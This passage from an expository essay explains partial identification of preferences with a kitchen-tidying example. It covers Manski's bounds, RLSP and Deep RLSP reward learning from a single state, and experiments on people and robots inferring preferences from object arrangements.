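In the second row, even the sign of the net value is unknown. But if the kitchen were clean on 75% of mornings, the same rough limits would give a π of at least 0.625 and a net value of at least 0.51. Under these limits, the midpoint between q0 and q1 must lie between 0.4 and 0.7, so a clean rate above 0.7 shows that the resident finds tidying worthwhile, and a rate below 0.4 shows that they don't.

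A positive net value could still come from someone who enjoys scrubbing and doesn't care about the result. If the learner also assumes that tidying isn't a pleasure (c ≥ 0), it can conclude with m = 0.75 that w is at least 1.28. This assumption is much weaker than assuming a state-only reward, which would set c to exactly zero.

Combining separate bounds can make the result too wide if the bounds cannot be reached together. With m = 0.55 and c = 0, w is the net value divided by the gap q1 − q0. No single pair of values gives a w above about 5.6, but dividing the largest net value, 1.95, by the smallest gap, 0.1, gives 19.5. These two values cannot occur together, because the net value is 1.95 only when q0 = 0.2 and the gap is 0.1 only when q0 = 0.5. Molinari calls a range like the one up to 19.5 an outer region, meaning that it contains every possible value but may also contain impossible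 ones.

With three actions, even exact knowledge of the dynamics can leave a range of possible frequencies for each action. Suppose the kitchen is clean after 90% of nights of tidying, 50% of nights with a quick wipe and 20% of nights of rest, and m is 0.55. At one extreme, the resident never rests, tidies on 12.5% of nights and wipes on the others. At the other, they never wipe, tidy on half of the nights and rest on the other half. Every other solution is a mix of these two, so the resident tidies on between 12.5% and 50% of nights. In every solution they tidy at least as often as they rest, so the learner can rule out a preference for resting over tidying, but it can't tell whether they prefer tidying to wiping.

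### Outcomes that never happened

Manski developed this approach for a problem with a different gap in the data. A researcher sees which option each person took and what followed, but never what would have followed from the other option. The kitchen camera has the same limitation. The success rate on nights when the resident tidied is a reliable estimate of how often tidying works in general only if it would have worked equally well on the nights when they rested. It might not have, because the resident may tidy mainly when they expect it to work.

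Suppose the camera shows the resident tidying on 60% of nights, and the kitchen is clean after 90% of those nights and 20% of the others. The nights they did tidy contribute 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the clean rate if they tidied every night. On the other 40% of nights, tidying might never have worked or might always have worked, so that rate lies between 0.54 and 0.94. By the same reasoning, resting every night would give a clean rate between 0.08 and 0.68. The effect of always tidying instead of always resting is therefore between −0.14 and 0.86.

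Written generally, for an outcome y that lies between 0 and 1,

E[y(1)] = E[y | took 1]P(took 1) + E[y(1) | took 0]P(took 0),

where y(1) is the outcome a person would have under option 1. The data determine every term except E[y(1) | took 0], which can be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds on E[y(1)] are thus as wide as the share of people who took option 0. With two options, the bounds on the difference between them always have a width of 1, and Molinari notes that they always include zero. However much data there is, some assumption is needed to establish even the direction of the effect.

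Different assumptions rule out different parts of the range. If tidying never makes a kitchen dirtier, the clean rate is at least the observed 0.62 with constant tidying and at most 0.62 with constant rest. The effect of tidying then lies between 0 and 0.86.

An exclusion restriction can establish the sign of the effect without that assumption. Suppose the resident tidies on 90% of the nights before guests come, and the kitchen is again clean after 90% of the nights they tidy and 20% of the nights they rest. From those nights alone, the probability of a clean kitchen if the resident always tidied is between 0.81 and 0.91. If expecting guests doesn't change what tidying or resting would achieve, the bounds from both kinds of night must hold, so the effect of tidying is positive, between 0.13 and 0.83. If the two ranges for always tidying had not overlapped, the learner would have had to reject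 the assumption about guests.

### A resident who knows when tidying will work

When choices are hidden, a learner may know what outcomes each option produces when everyone takes it, but not who takes which option. Manski named this the mixing problem in *What Do Controlled Experiments Reveal about Outcomes When Treatments Vary?* (1993), and a later version appeared as *The Mixing Problem in Programme Evaluation* (1997). His example is the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment that began in Michigan in 1962. By age nineteen, 67% of the children who received the programme had graduated from high school, compared with 49% of the control group. Manski asked what the graduation rate would be if some children received the programme and others didn't.

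The answer need not lie between 49% and 67%. The two percentages add up to 116%, so at least 16% of children would graduate either way. If the overlap is that small, a policy that gave every child the worse option for them would produce a rate of 16%, and one that gave every child the better option would produce 100%. Manski then added assumptions:

| Assumption | Graduation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% to 100% |
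| Graduating with the programme is statistically unrelated to graduating without it | 33% to 83% |
| The programme never prevents a child from graduating | 49% to 67% |
| Every child gets the option that is better for them | 67% to 100% |
| Half of the children get the programme | 17% to 99% |
| Half get it, regardless of how they would fare | 58% |

Knowing what share of children take part narrows the range of possible graduation rates a good deal when nearly all or nearly none do. If nine in ten get the programme, the graduation rate must be between 57% and 77%. But if half get it, knowing the share barely narrows the range unless the researcher also knows how the children were selected. The 58% in the last row assumes that selection had nothing to do with how each child would fare. The kitchen's mixture equation similarly assumes that the decision to tidy is unrelated to whether tidying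 would work that night.

To see what happens without it, suppose that q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.2 and tidying never makes the kitchen dirtier. Then on 20% of nights the kitchen will be clean whatever the resident does, and on 10% it will be messy whatever they do. On the remaining 70%, tidying decides the result. If m is 0.55, the resident tidied on half of the nights when it mattered, which is 35% of all nights. On the 30% when it didn't matter, the state of the kitchen doesn't show whether they tidied. So π could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, whereas the mixture equation gives 0.5. Manski's bounds for a known share of participants imply the same range even if tidying sometimes makes the kitchen dirtier.

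The difference also affects the inferred preference. If a resident can tell on which nights tidying matters, and tidies on half of those nights, logit choice implies w = c, whereas the mixture equation would give 0.7w = c.

### Combining separate records

A learner may instead know how often people tidy, perhaps from a survey about housework, but not what tidying does. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, solved a problem with the same structure, and published a version of it in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They considered a dataset in which up to a fraction λ of the records are errors, and nobody knows which ones. If a share m of all records has some property, the share among the correct records lies between

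(m − λ)/(1 − λ) and m/(1 − λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. For the lower bound, every error has the property. For the upper bound, none does.

The formula applies to the kitchen if we treat mornings after rest as "errors" in a record of mornings after tidying. With a clean rate of 0.62 and tidying on 60% of nights, q1 is between 0.37 and 1. Horowitz and Manski point out that econometricians use the same model for switching regressions, where one of two regimes produced each observation and the researcher can't see which.

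They applied their bounds to American household incomes in 1989. In up to 12.1% of the sampled households, somebody hadn't been interviewed or had given incomplete answers, and the Census Bureau had filled in the gaps with estimates. Without any assumption about what those households would have reported, the median could have been anywhere from about $22,000 to $37,300. A fairly small share of missing answers can therefore produce a wide range, although the bounds still excluded a median of, say, $40,000.

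Cross and Manski (2000), in *Regressions, Short and Long*, studied what a researcher can learn by combining two such records. Their main example is voting. Official results show how each district voted, and a census shows its ethnic composition, but the ballot is secret, so no record shows how each group voted. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, illustrate the simplest case with a 1953 example by Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis. In Chicago in 1940, 33,674 of 409,853 employed women worked in domestic service, and 27,601 of the employed women were not white. These totals imply that between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women worked in domestic service, but the share of employed non-white women who did could be anything from 0 to 100%.

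For the kitchen, the two records require that 0.6q1 + 0.4q0 = 0.62. The possible solutions range from q1 = 1 and q0 = 0.05 to q1 = 0.37 and q0 = 1, so the learner can't tell from the records whether tidying helps. If the learner assumes that tidying does no harm, q1 is at least 0.62 and q0 is at most 0.62. If it also assumes a state-only reward and that the households are alike, w is at least 0.43. There is no upper limit on w, because the effect of tidying might be tiny.

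Data from a second neighbourhood could identify q1 and q0 if tidying has the same effects in both places. If people there tidy on 30% of nights and 41% of kitchens are clean, the two neighbourhoods' equations give q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.2. Cho and Manski trace the assumption of constant effects to the statistician Leo Goodman, who warned in 1953 that it holds only in very special circumstances. The learner could test the assumption with a third neighbourhood, because three equations in two unknowns usually have no solution if it is false.

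### Choices without menus, and menus without people

Researchers may see what people choose without knowing what else they could have chosen. The kitchen camera might show tidying on 60% of nights, but on some nights the resident may have had no real choice, perhaps because the sink was blocked or the landlord was coming. If that happened on at most 20% of nights, the formula for errors puts the tidying rate on the other nights between 50% and 75%. The net value of tidying is then between 0 and 1.10, instead of the single value 0.4.

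Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, study this problem without assuming anything about people's menus except a minimum size. Suppose there are five options and everyone considers at least three. Each person's menu is missing at most two options, so their choice must be one of their three favourites. For any one or two of the options, then, the share of people who choose one of them can't exceed the share who have one of them among their three favourites. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that the full list of such inequalities gives sharp bounds on preferences.

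Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households choosing a deductible (the part of a claim the customer pays) for car collision insurance. Earlier studies had often found risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. They found that low risk aversion could explain the data, with at least a quarter of households close to indifferent to risk, but only if more than three in four households had chosen from a limited menu. Researchers who assumed full menus could therefore mistake an option a household never considered for one it disliked.

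*Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) shows that with four or more options, the distribution of preference orderings in a population isn't point-identified, even if researchers know what share of people would choose each option from every possible menu. Suppose there are four ways to spend an evening, and everyone prefers both tidying and resting to both cooking and going out. Half the people prefer tidying to resting, and half prefer cooking to going out. The people who prefer tidying may be the same ones who prefer cooking, or they may be the ones who prefer going out. Every menu produces the same shares in both cases, so the proportion of people who prefer both tidying to resting and cooking to going out could be anywhere from zero to one half.

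Sher and colleagues compute bounds of this kind by linear programming, finding the largest and smallest shares that fit all the observed choices. They also show that some quantities can still be identified exactly, such as the share of people who would prefer one menu to another. Following the same people across several menus would identify the whole distribution of preferences.

All of these methods assume that people can rank their options. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021, revised 2025) drops that assumption and allows that some people may be unable to compare two options and simply pick one. If 60% of people choose tidying over resting, the share who prefer tidying can be anything from 0 to 60%.

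Beresteanu and Rigotti use the order of names on a ballot as their exclusion restriction, since it can affect votes but presumably not preferences. If a candidate in a two-way race wins 55% of the vote when listed first and 50% when listed second, then at most 50% of voters can prefer that candidate and at most 45% can prefer the rival. At least 5% therefore have no ranking of the two. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply this reasoning to precinct results from two Ohio Supreme Court races in 2018, where the ballot didn't show party affiliation and more than a fifth of the people who turned out left these races blank. The order of names had a noticeable but small effect on the bounds.

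### Work, leisure and taxes

In *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, Manski (2014) asks what we can learn from people's working hours about how they would respond to a different tax. He begins by assuming only that people prefer more income and more leisure. In a small example, the answer depends heavily on how much the person works now. The person can work full-time, half-time or not at all, and these options pay 80, 40 and 0 a day after a 20% tax. If the tax rises to 40%, the options pay 60, 30 and 0.

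A person who doesn't work under the old tax won't start under the new one, because they had already turned down both kinds of work at better pay. A person who works half-time might carry on, quit, or go full-time because they can't live on 30 a day. If the government instead abolished the tax, half-time work would pay 50. The half-time worker might then go full-time, but we could be sure they wouldn't quit, since they already preferred working for 40 to not working.

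So the data may determine a person's response exactly, bound it, or leave it completely open. Manski then considers stronger assumptions, such as that groups facing different taxes have the same distribution of preferences, or that everyone's utility function belongs to a standard family. These also generally give only bounds. The government therefore can't fully predict the revenue from a new tax, or calculate how much better or worse off people would be.

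Most economists studying labour supply reach a more definite conclusion, that higher taxes usually reduce work. Manski suspects that they agree because of their models, which generally assume that hours always move in one direction as pay rises, and that everyone in a broad demographic group would adjust their hours in the same way. But some people may work more when taxes rise and others less. He sees no way forward except richer data, such as records of the same person under several tax schedules, or people's own predictions of what they would choose.

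### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Bounds give researchers a range instead of a single answer, and sometimes the range is too wide to settle the question. For example, with a clean rate of 0.55 and only rough limits on q1 and q0, a robot cannot tell whether the resident finds tidying worthwhile.

But whether a range is too wide depends on the question. Cho and Manski describe an exercise in which Cross and Manski asked how the 1996 US presidential election would have turned out if the electorate had had the age and ethnic composition forecast for 2004 or 2020, with each group in each state voting as it did in 1996. The Democratic candidate actually won with 379 electoral votes. Nobody knows how each group voted, so Cross and Manski computed bounds. With the 2004 population, the Democrat would have won between 302 and 477 electoral votes. That range is 175 votes wide, but all of it is above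 the 270 needed to win, so the result would have been the same. With the 2020 population, the range was 51 to 538, and either party could have won.

Researchers can test bounds when they later learn the true values. Wenxin Jiang, Gary King and colleagues, in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, collected 8,430 datasets in which both the totals and the hidden individual behaviour were known. They narrowed the bounds of Duncan and Davis by assuming that a group's behaviour varies linearly with the composition of its district. According to a summary by PoliSciData, 88% of the datasets met their rule for using the new bounds. In those, the bounds became about 44% narrower on average and still contained the true value about 99% of the time. The original bounds always contain the true value if the totals are correct, so the new ones are much more precise but slightly less reliable.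 A learner trying to infer preferences would find this tradeoff harder to check, because it has no collection of cases in which the true preferences are known.

A point estimate can also fail to show how much it depends on the model. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reanalysed a survey in which residents of the southern Appalachians chose between plans to restore streams, forests and bird populations damaged by acid rain. A mixed logit model, which allows tastes to vary between households, had estimated the average household's willingness to pay for a set of improvements at $49. Banzhaf assumed much less about the form of preferences and obtained bounds of $44 to $210. The logit estimate is near the lower bound, so a policy costing $100 per household would fail a cost-benefit test under the logit model but might pass under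 the weaker assumptions.

Banzhaf's range would shrink somewhat if the same households made more choices, but the kitchen's range would not shrink with more choices. When no consistent preference could explain the choices, his method makes the smallest possible adjustments. Only 3% of observations needed adjusting, so the results are less sensitive to that decision than they might have been.

Bounds can be wrong if the assumptions behind them are false. If tidying in this kitchen works 95% of the time, a range for q1 that stops at 0.9 is wrong, and everything the learner calculates from it may be wrong too. Cho and Manski recommend adding assumptions in order of plausibility, so that readers can stop at the last one they believe. Researchers who disagree about the later assumptions can still agree on the bounds derived from the earlier ones.

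### What a prior adds

A Bayesian learner can go beyond a range by starting with a prior, a probability for each possible combination of q1, q0 and π, and updating it after each morning's observation. In ordinary statistical problems, two learners with different priors come to agree as the data accumulate, provided neither has ruled out the truth. Here, they may never agree on how likely each combination within the identified set is.

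Two learners might both treat every q1 between 0.6 and 0.9, and every q0 between 0.2 and 0.5, as equally likely. One favours high tidying rates (a prior density of 2π) and starts out 75% confident that the resident tidies on more than half of nights. The other favours low rates (a density of 2(1 − π)) and starts at 25%. After unlimited mornings with a clean rate of 0.55, the first learner is 64% confident and the second 36%. They are closer together because the observations rule out every combination of π, q1 and q0 that doesn't give a clean rate of 0.55. But the remaining combinations all predict the mornings equally well, so their relative probabilities still come from the priors, and further mornings won't change them.

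A prior that looks neutral can also produce confidence that the data don't support. A third learner also starts with every π equally likely, and ends up 85% sure that the resident tidies on between 25% and 75% of nights. The data and the limits on q1 and q0 allow anything from 12.5% to 87.5%, and give no reason to think any part of that range is more likely than another. The extra confidence comes from treating all values of q1 and q0 as equally likely, because more of the pairs that fit the data give middling values of π than extreme ones.

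Priors can still be useful. If time-use surveys show that most people in similar flats tidy on about half of nights, a learner that reports only the bounds ignores useful evidence. A learner that has to act also needs a way to choose within the range, whether a prior or a rule such as minimising its largest possible regret. But when the posterior is much narrower than the bounds, observing more mornings won't show whether the prior was right. The learner would have to check the prior another way, for instance by finding out whether this resident resembles the people surveyed.

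## What can be read from a single state of the world?

A robot that has just arrived in someone's home can learn only from the state it finds. Shah and colleagues argued in 2019 that even this is evidence of what people want, because people have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot gets there. In their main example, a woman called Alice crosses a room with a vase in the middle, and the robot later finds the vase unbroken.

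Suppose Alice could have taken any of four equally convenient routes across the room, three of which would have broken the vase. The vase would survive a quarter of the time if she didn't care about it, and nearly always if she was careful. Finding it whole therefore favours carefulness over indifference by about 4 to 1, and a robot that initially thought both equally likely should now be 80% sure that she was careful. If she had crossed the room three times, the ratio would be 64 to 1. But if no sensible route goes near the vase, it survives either way, so the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing about whether she cared.

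A state is informative when someone who didn't care would rarely have produced it. A clean kitchen is much weaker evidence than the vase. With the usual q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.2 and a state-only reward, an indifferent resident tidies half the time and has a clean kitchen on 55% of mornings, while even the keenest resident has one on at most 90%. One clean morning therefore favours the keenest resident over the indifferent one by only 1.6 to 1.

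### Adding up the possible pasts

The algorithm that Shah and colleagues built on this idea is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice took T steps from a starting state s₋T to the observed state s₀. Her reward for a state is θ·f(s), where f(s) lists the state's features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ gives each feature a weight. For any θ, logit choice gives her policy. The probability of the observed state is then a sum over every past that could have led to it:

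p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(s₋T) Π π(aₜ|sₜ,θ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

The algorithm adjusts θ to make this probability as large as possible. To find the direction in which to move, it uses the fact that

∇ log p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(past|s₀,θ) ∇ log p(past,s₀|θ).

The gradient is an average over the possible pasts, each weighted by its probability given the observed state and the current θ. When transitions are deterministic, the gradient for one past is the total of the features along it, minus the total expected from someone with the current θ who started in the same state. The number of pasts grows very quickly with T, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them because it works forward one step at a time and keeps running totals for each state.

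In the example with four routes, let θ be the reward for a broken vase. The algorithm starts at θ = 0, where Alice would break the vase with probability 0.75. The vase is whole in every past that fits the observation, so the gradient is 0 − 0.75 and the algorithm lowers θ. At θ = −5, Alice would break the vase only 2% of the time. The gradient is then about −0.02, and it stays negative however far θ falls.

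The likelihood alone would therefore push θ towards minus infinity. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the estimate of θ is −0.62, which describes someone who would still break the vase on 62% of crossings. If it is 10, the estimate is −4.2, which describes someone who would break it on 4%. The robot can infer from the unbroken vase which way Alice's preference probably points, but its estimate of how strong that preference is comes mostly from the prior.

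The robot also has to know the dynamics, the relevant features, the horizon T and either the starting state or a distribution over it. It has to assume that the human follows a logit choice rule and that the reward depends only on the state. Shah and colleagues call the assumptions of known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic. They also describe a version that samples many values of θ instead of returning one, which could show which weights remain uncertain given the state. They didn't test it further because it was slower and noisier in early trials.

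### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Because the inferred reward usually rates the observed state very highly, a robot that followed it alone would tend to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot an incomplete instruction, such as going to a purple door, and added the inferred reward to it. They compared this robot with three others in small grid worlds. One followed the instruction alone, one also paid a penalty for changing any feature of the starting state, and one paid a penalty for making other states harder to reach. In these tests, RLSP knew where Alice had started:

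| Environment | Instruction alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | succeeds | if penalty is small | if penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
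| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first room, RLSP inferred that Alice disliked broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because most routes that left the vase intact crossed a carpet. A single state isn't enough to distinguish a preference from something that tends to accompany it.

The second room added a toy train that ran by itself and would break if the robot stepped on it. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, while the robot penalized for change broke the train immediately, which kept it from moving.

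In the apple world, the robot had no instructions. Alice's basket had started empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot continued harvesting them.

In the battery world, a train would stop after ten steps unless it got a new battery. Alice had started with two batteries. One was gone, and the train was still running. RLSP inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, because this state fits the two explanations almost equally well. The robot succeeded anyway, since either preference was a reason to put the last battery in the train. If there had been a bin, the inferred dislike of batteries might have led the robot to throw the last one away.

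RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice but in the robot's way. The likelihood ratio is 1 in this case, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

### Where did Alice start, and how long ago?

When Shah and colleagues didn't tell RLSP where Alice had started and let it treat every starting state as equally likely, the robot avoided the far-away vase, because some starting states would have put the vase in her way. For example, if half of them led to the choice between four routes, an indifferent Alice would leave the vase intact 62.5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.6 instead of 1.

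I'd be wrong to count this as better evidence about Alice, though, because she had never in fact been near the vase.

 The algorithm gave weight to journeys she hadn't made, and it would have reached the same conclusion if she had been indifferent to vases.

In the other worlds, not knowing the starting state mostly weakened the inferences. For example, the basket might already have held an apple or two, so the two apples were weaker evidence of a preference. The uncertainty also removed the spurious preference for carpets, because many of the additional possible pasts didn't involve crossing one.

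The assumed horizon matters more. If RLSP assumes that Alice has taken only one or two steps, it learns little, because those steps could have served many goals. If the assumed horizon is too long, RLSP still tends to learn what to avoid, since a vase that is intact after a hundred steps suggests that Alice took care not to break it, but it gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if Alice picked only two apples in a hundred steps, RLSP infers that she doesn't want apples very much. In the battery world, a horizon of 100 steps implies that Alice waited until the 98th to replace the battery, which hardly any reward would explain. Shah and colleagues found that RLSP with a wrong horizon performed no worse than following the instruction alone, but they caution that this may be specific to their grid worlds.

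### Running time backwards

RLSP's running totals are practical only when there are few enough states to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full sum with a sample of possible pasts. Its method, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state, and another to predict which state came before that action. Deep RLSP applies the two networks repeatedly to simulate backwards from the observed state. It then starts at the beginning of each simulated past and simulates forwards, with a person who acts on the currently inferred reward. Finally, it raises the reward of features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers the reward of those more common in the forward runs.

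Deep RLSP still needs a simulator of the environment, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown dynamics. It learns its own features by training a network to compress many states into short codes and reconstruct the states from those codes. Lindner and colleagues explain that it couldn't learn the features from the observed state alone, because it might assign a high reward to that exact state and none to any other. The additional states help it learn which differences between states might matter.

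They tested the method on simulated bodies, giving it one state from an agent already trained on the true reward. The table compares the resulting scores with those of a simpler method, which rewards any state whose features resemble the observed one and ignores how it came about:

| Task | Agent trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
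| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler method had the higher average on three of the four tasks. A state in these simulations includes the speed of every joint, which a photograph would not show, so one state of a running cheetah already contains much of what running is. On the pendulum, Deep RLSP's average over three runs has a standard error of 299, which is consistent with one run nearly succeeding and two failing. The researchers also had to add recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum to the training data, because under random actions the pendulum fell too quickly for the networks to learn what balance looks like.

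Simulating the past was more useful for an unusual skill. From one state of a cheetah balanced on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell, and the methods based on resemblance did much worse. Jumping was harder to learn because one state in mid-air doesn't show the whole jump, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match it well.

Deep RLSP also does without information about where the person started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing Alice leave San Francisco airport. Which flight she took depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo, and we can't tell which from seeing her at the airport. Without information about the starting point, the method could infer that the past looked just like the present and that the person did nothing. This didn't happen in their experiments, but many clean kitchens can be explained by assuming that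 they were already clean and the person did nothing.

Lindner and colleagues note that if Bob is too busy to clean, his messy room doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. In the kitchen example, the resident with w = 10 and c = 7 is as likely to leave a mess as the one who cares about neither cleanliness nor effort. Under a model with a state-only reward, the mess will count as evidence that Bob likes it, unless the model includes whatever else he was doing.

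### Cookie crumbs and open drawers

People make inferences from single states too. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 participants plans of rooms with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a small pile of cookie crumbs. The participants judged which door someone had come through and which goal that person was heading for.

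The researchers compared these judgments with a model much like RLSP. It assumes that people take efficient routes and are equally likely to drop crumbs at any point along the way, so crumbs at a particular point are less probable on a long route than on a short one. If the only route to one goal through the crumbs is 5 squares long and the only route to another is 10, the crumbs are twice as probable if the person was heading for the first goal. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' average judgments, compared with 0.49 for a statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal.

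In another experiment, participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings predicted the first group's judgments with a correlation of 0.89. This supports the idea that people reconstruct what happened before they infer why.

High correlations with the model don't show that the judgments were accurate, since nobody had really walked through these rooms. The instructions also gave participants much of the information missing from the crumbs, including that someone had been there, that the person was going straight to one of the three goals, and that every door was equally likely. When Lopez-Brau and colleagues instead showed 160 people which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits, the participants' judgments shifted roughly as the model predicted, with a correlation of 0.91.

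*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed RLSP's dependence on a fixed horizon. Its model allows for pasts of every length and for the person being partway to a goal when observed. The method traces paths backwards from the observed state, much as graphics software traces light backwards from a camera. In a simple grid, it took 10 samples per goal, compared with more than 300,000 in earlier work.

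The model's answers also correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 people on harder problems. In one, a fire alarm had interrupted someone who was spelling a word with letter blocks, and participants had to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched. But Chandra and colleagues give the model a list of possible goals and assume that each person has exactly one. We can often infer one gem out of three from a single state, but we are much less able to infer the value of w, which could be any number.

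Outside the laboratory, people first have to decide whether anyone was involved. *Traces of Our Past*, a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), reports that from infancy, people associate order with a person's presence. This tendency can disappear or even reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. People use their knowledge of physics to judge what would have happened if nobody had acted, as RLSP uses the known dynamics.

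The absence of a trace is also evidence against actions that would probably have left one. *What happened here?* (Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger) studied this inference in children. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, but lifting one that covers a few large rocks may leave no sign, so a bare table is evidence against the first action but not the second.

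Traces can reveal what someone knew as well as what they wanted. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which children looked at a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. From the pattern, the children could infer whether someone had been searching for something or just playing, and how sure that person had been of where to look.

### Where do the mugs go?

Robots that tidy usually skip the reconstruction and treat an arranged room as an example of what its owner likes, using other people's rooms to fill the gaps. An early method, *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015), predicts which shelf a person would choose for an object from where they have put other things and from patterns in many users' preferences. *Knolling Bot* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a robot on layouts that somebody has already judged tidy,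 so that it can predict where the next object should go, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, asked 75 people to arrange scenes such as a dining table and a desk in a simulator. Their network, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangement into a few numbers and uses them to predict where that person would put other objects. When the researchers hid the fork from a table setting, NeatNet placed it within 1.2 centimetres of its true position on average. Using the other users' average position gave an error of 15 centimetres, probably because left-handed and right-handed people lay forks on different sides. A person's arrangement adds little to the prediction when nearly everyone puts an object in the same place. For the plate, the average position did slightly better than NeatNet (1.6 centimetres against 2.0).

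NeatNet doesn't need to model how each object got to its position, because the participants deliberately arranged every object. In a real home, a mug may be on the sofa because someone forgot it, and a robot that treats every position as a choice will wrongly learn that mugs belong on sofas.

A single arrangement also doesn't show whether a position matters to the person. Suppose the mugs are on the left of two identical shelves. Some people always use the same shelf, and others choose a shelf at random each time. If the robot has no reason to expect one shelf over the other, the probability of finding the mugs on the left is one half for both kinds of person, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the robot sees six separate arrangements with the mugs on the left every time, the ratio is 32 to 1 in favour of a fixed place.

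For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange six sets of household objects each, in pantries, fridges and other furniture. The arrangements were less consistent than the fixed rules that earlier researchers had often used to simulate users. Ramachandruni and Chernova then removed some objects from one arrangement and tested whether seven methods could put them back where the person had. Their own method, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to turn a person's earlier arrangements into a list that allows several acceptable places for each kind of object. It then positions the missing objects based on the list and the objects already in place.

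| Method | Earlier arrangements | Current scene | Language model | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | yes | yes | yes | 59% |
| APRICOT, without questions to the user | yes | yes | yes | 53% |
| TidyBot | one only | no | yes | 44% |
| ConSOR | no | yes | no | 37% |
| Collaborative filtering | yes | no | no | 28% |
| NeatNet | yes | no | no | 28% |
| Extended collaborative filtering | yes | yes | no | 23% |

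Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that combining earlier arrangements with the current scene works better than using either alone. This holds among the methods with a language model. Among the four without one, the best used only the current scene, and the one that used both came last. The researchers attribute that partly to a shortage of training examples for each room. The clearest pattern is that all three methods with a language model beat all four without one, although the researchers hadn't trained the language model on any of these arrangements.

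The language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, had presumably learned from its training text which things people in general tend to keep together. A newer model would probably have more of this general knowledge, but no amount of it would reveal from one arrangement whether a particular person cares which shelf the mugs are on. Human judges also struggled. The researchers asked 108 raters to compare four methods' predictions, with three raters for each example. In 27% of responses to the examples with grids of identical shelves, raters said that none of the predictions matched the person's preferences, and some of these raters wrote that the preferences themselves were unclear.

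## What if people hold false beliefs or choose badly?

So far the learner has used q1 and q0 for two different jobs. To work out from the mornings how often the resident tidies, it needs the effect that tidying actually has. To work out from those choices what the resident wants, it needs the effect that the resident expects. Let g be the actual gap between q1 and q0, and let b be the gap the resident believes in. Under logit choice,

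π = (m − q0)/g, and w = (log odds of tidying + c)/b.

Assuming rational expectations lets the learner use one number for both gaps. Without that assumption, the learner can't determine w, even with perfect knowledge of how the kitchen behaves.

Suppose the kitchen is clean on 55% of mornings, with the usual q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.2, so the resident tidies on half of all nights. Suppose the learner also knows that the effort of tidying is c = 0.7. The log odds of tidying are zero, so w = 0.7/b. A resident who knows that tidying raises the chance of a clean kitchen by 0.7 has w = 1. A resident who thinks it raises the chance by only 0.1 has w = 7, and so cares seven times as much about a clean kitchen.

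Both residents produce the same mornings and the same camera footage. But if someone told them how well tidying works, the first would carry on as before, and the second would start tidying on 98.5% of nights. A machine that did the tidying for them would be worth 0.7 a night to the first and 4.9 to the second.

### Generous or cautious?

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that this problem affects most research on choice under uncertainty. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski compares selfish proposers, who care only about their own payoff, with fair-minded ones, who maximise the product of the two payoffs. With $12 to share, their best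 offers depend on what they expect the responder to do:

| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish offer | Fair-minded offer |
|---|---|---|
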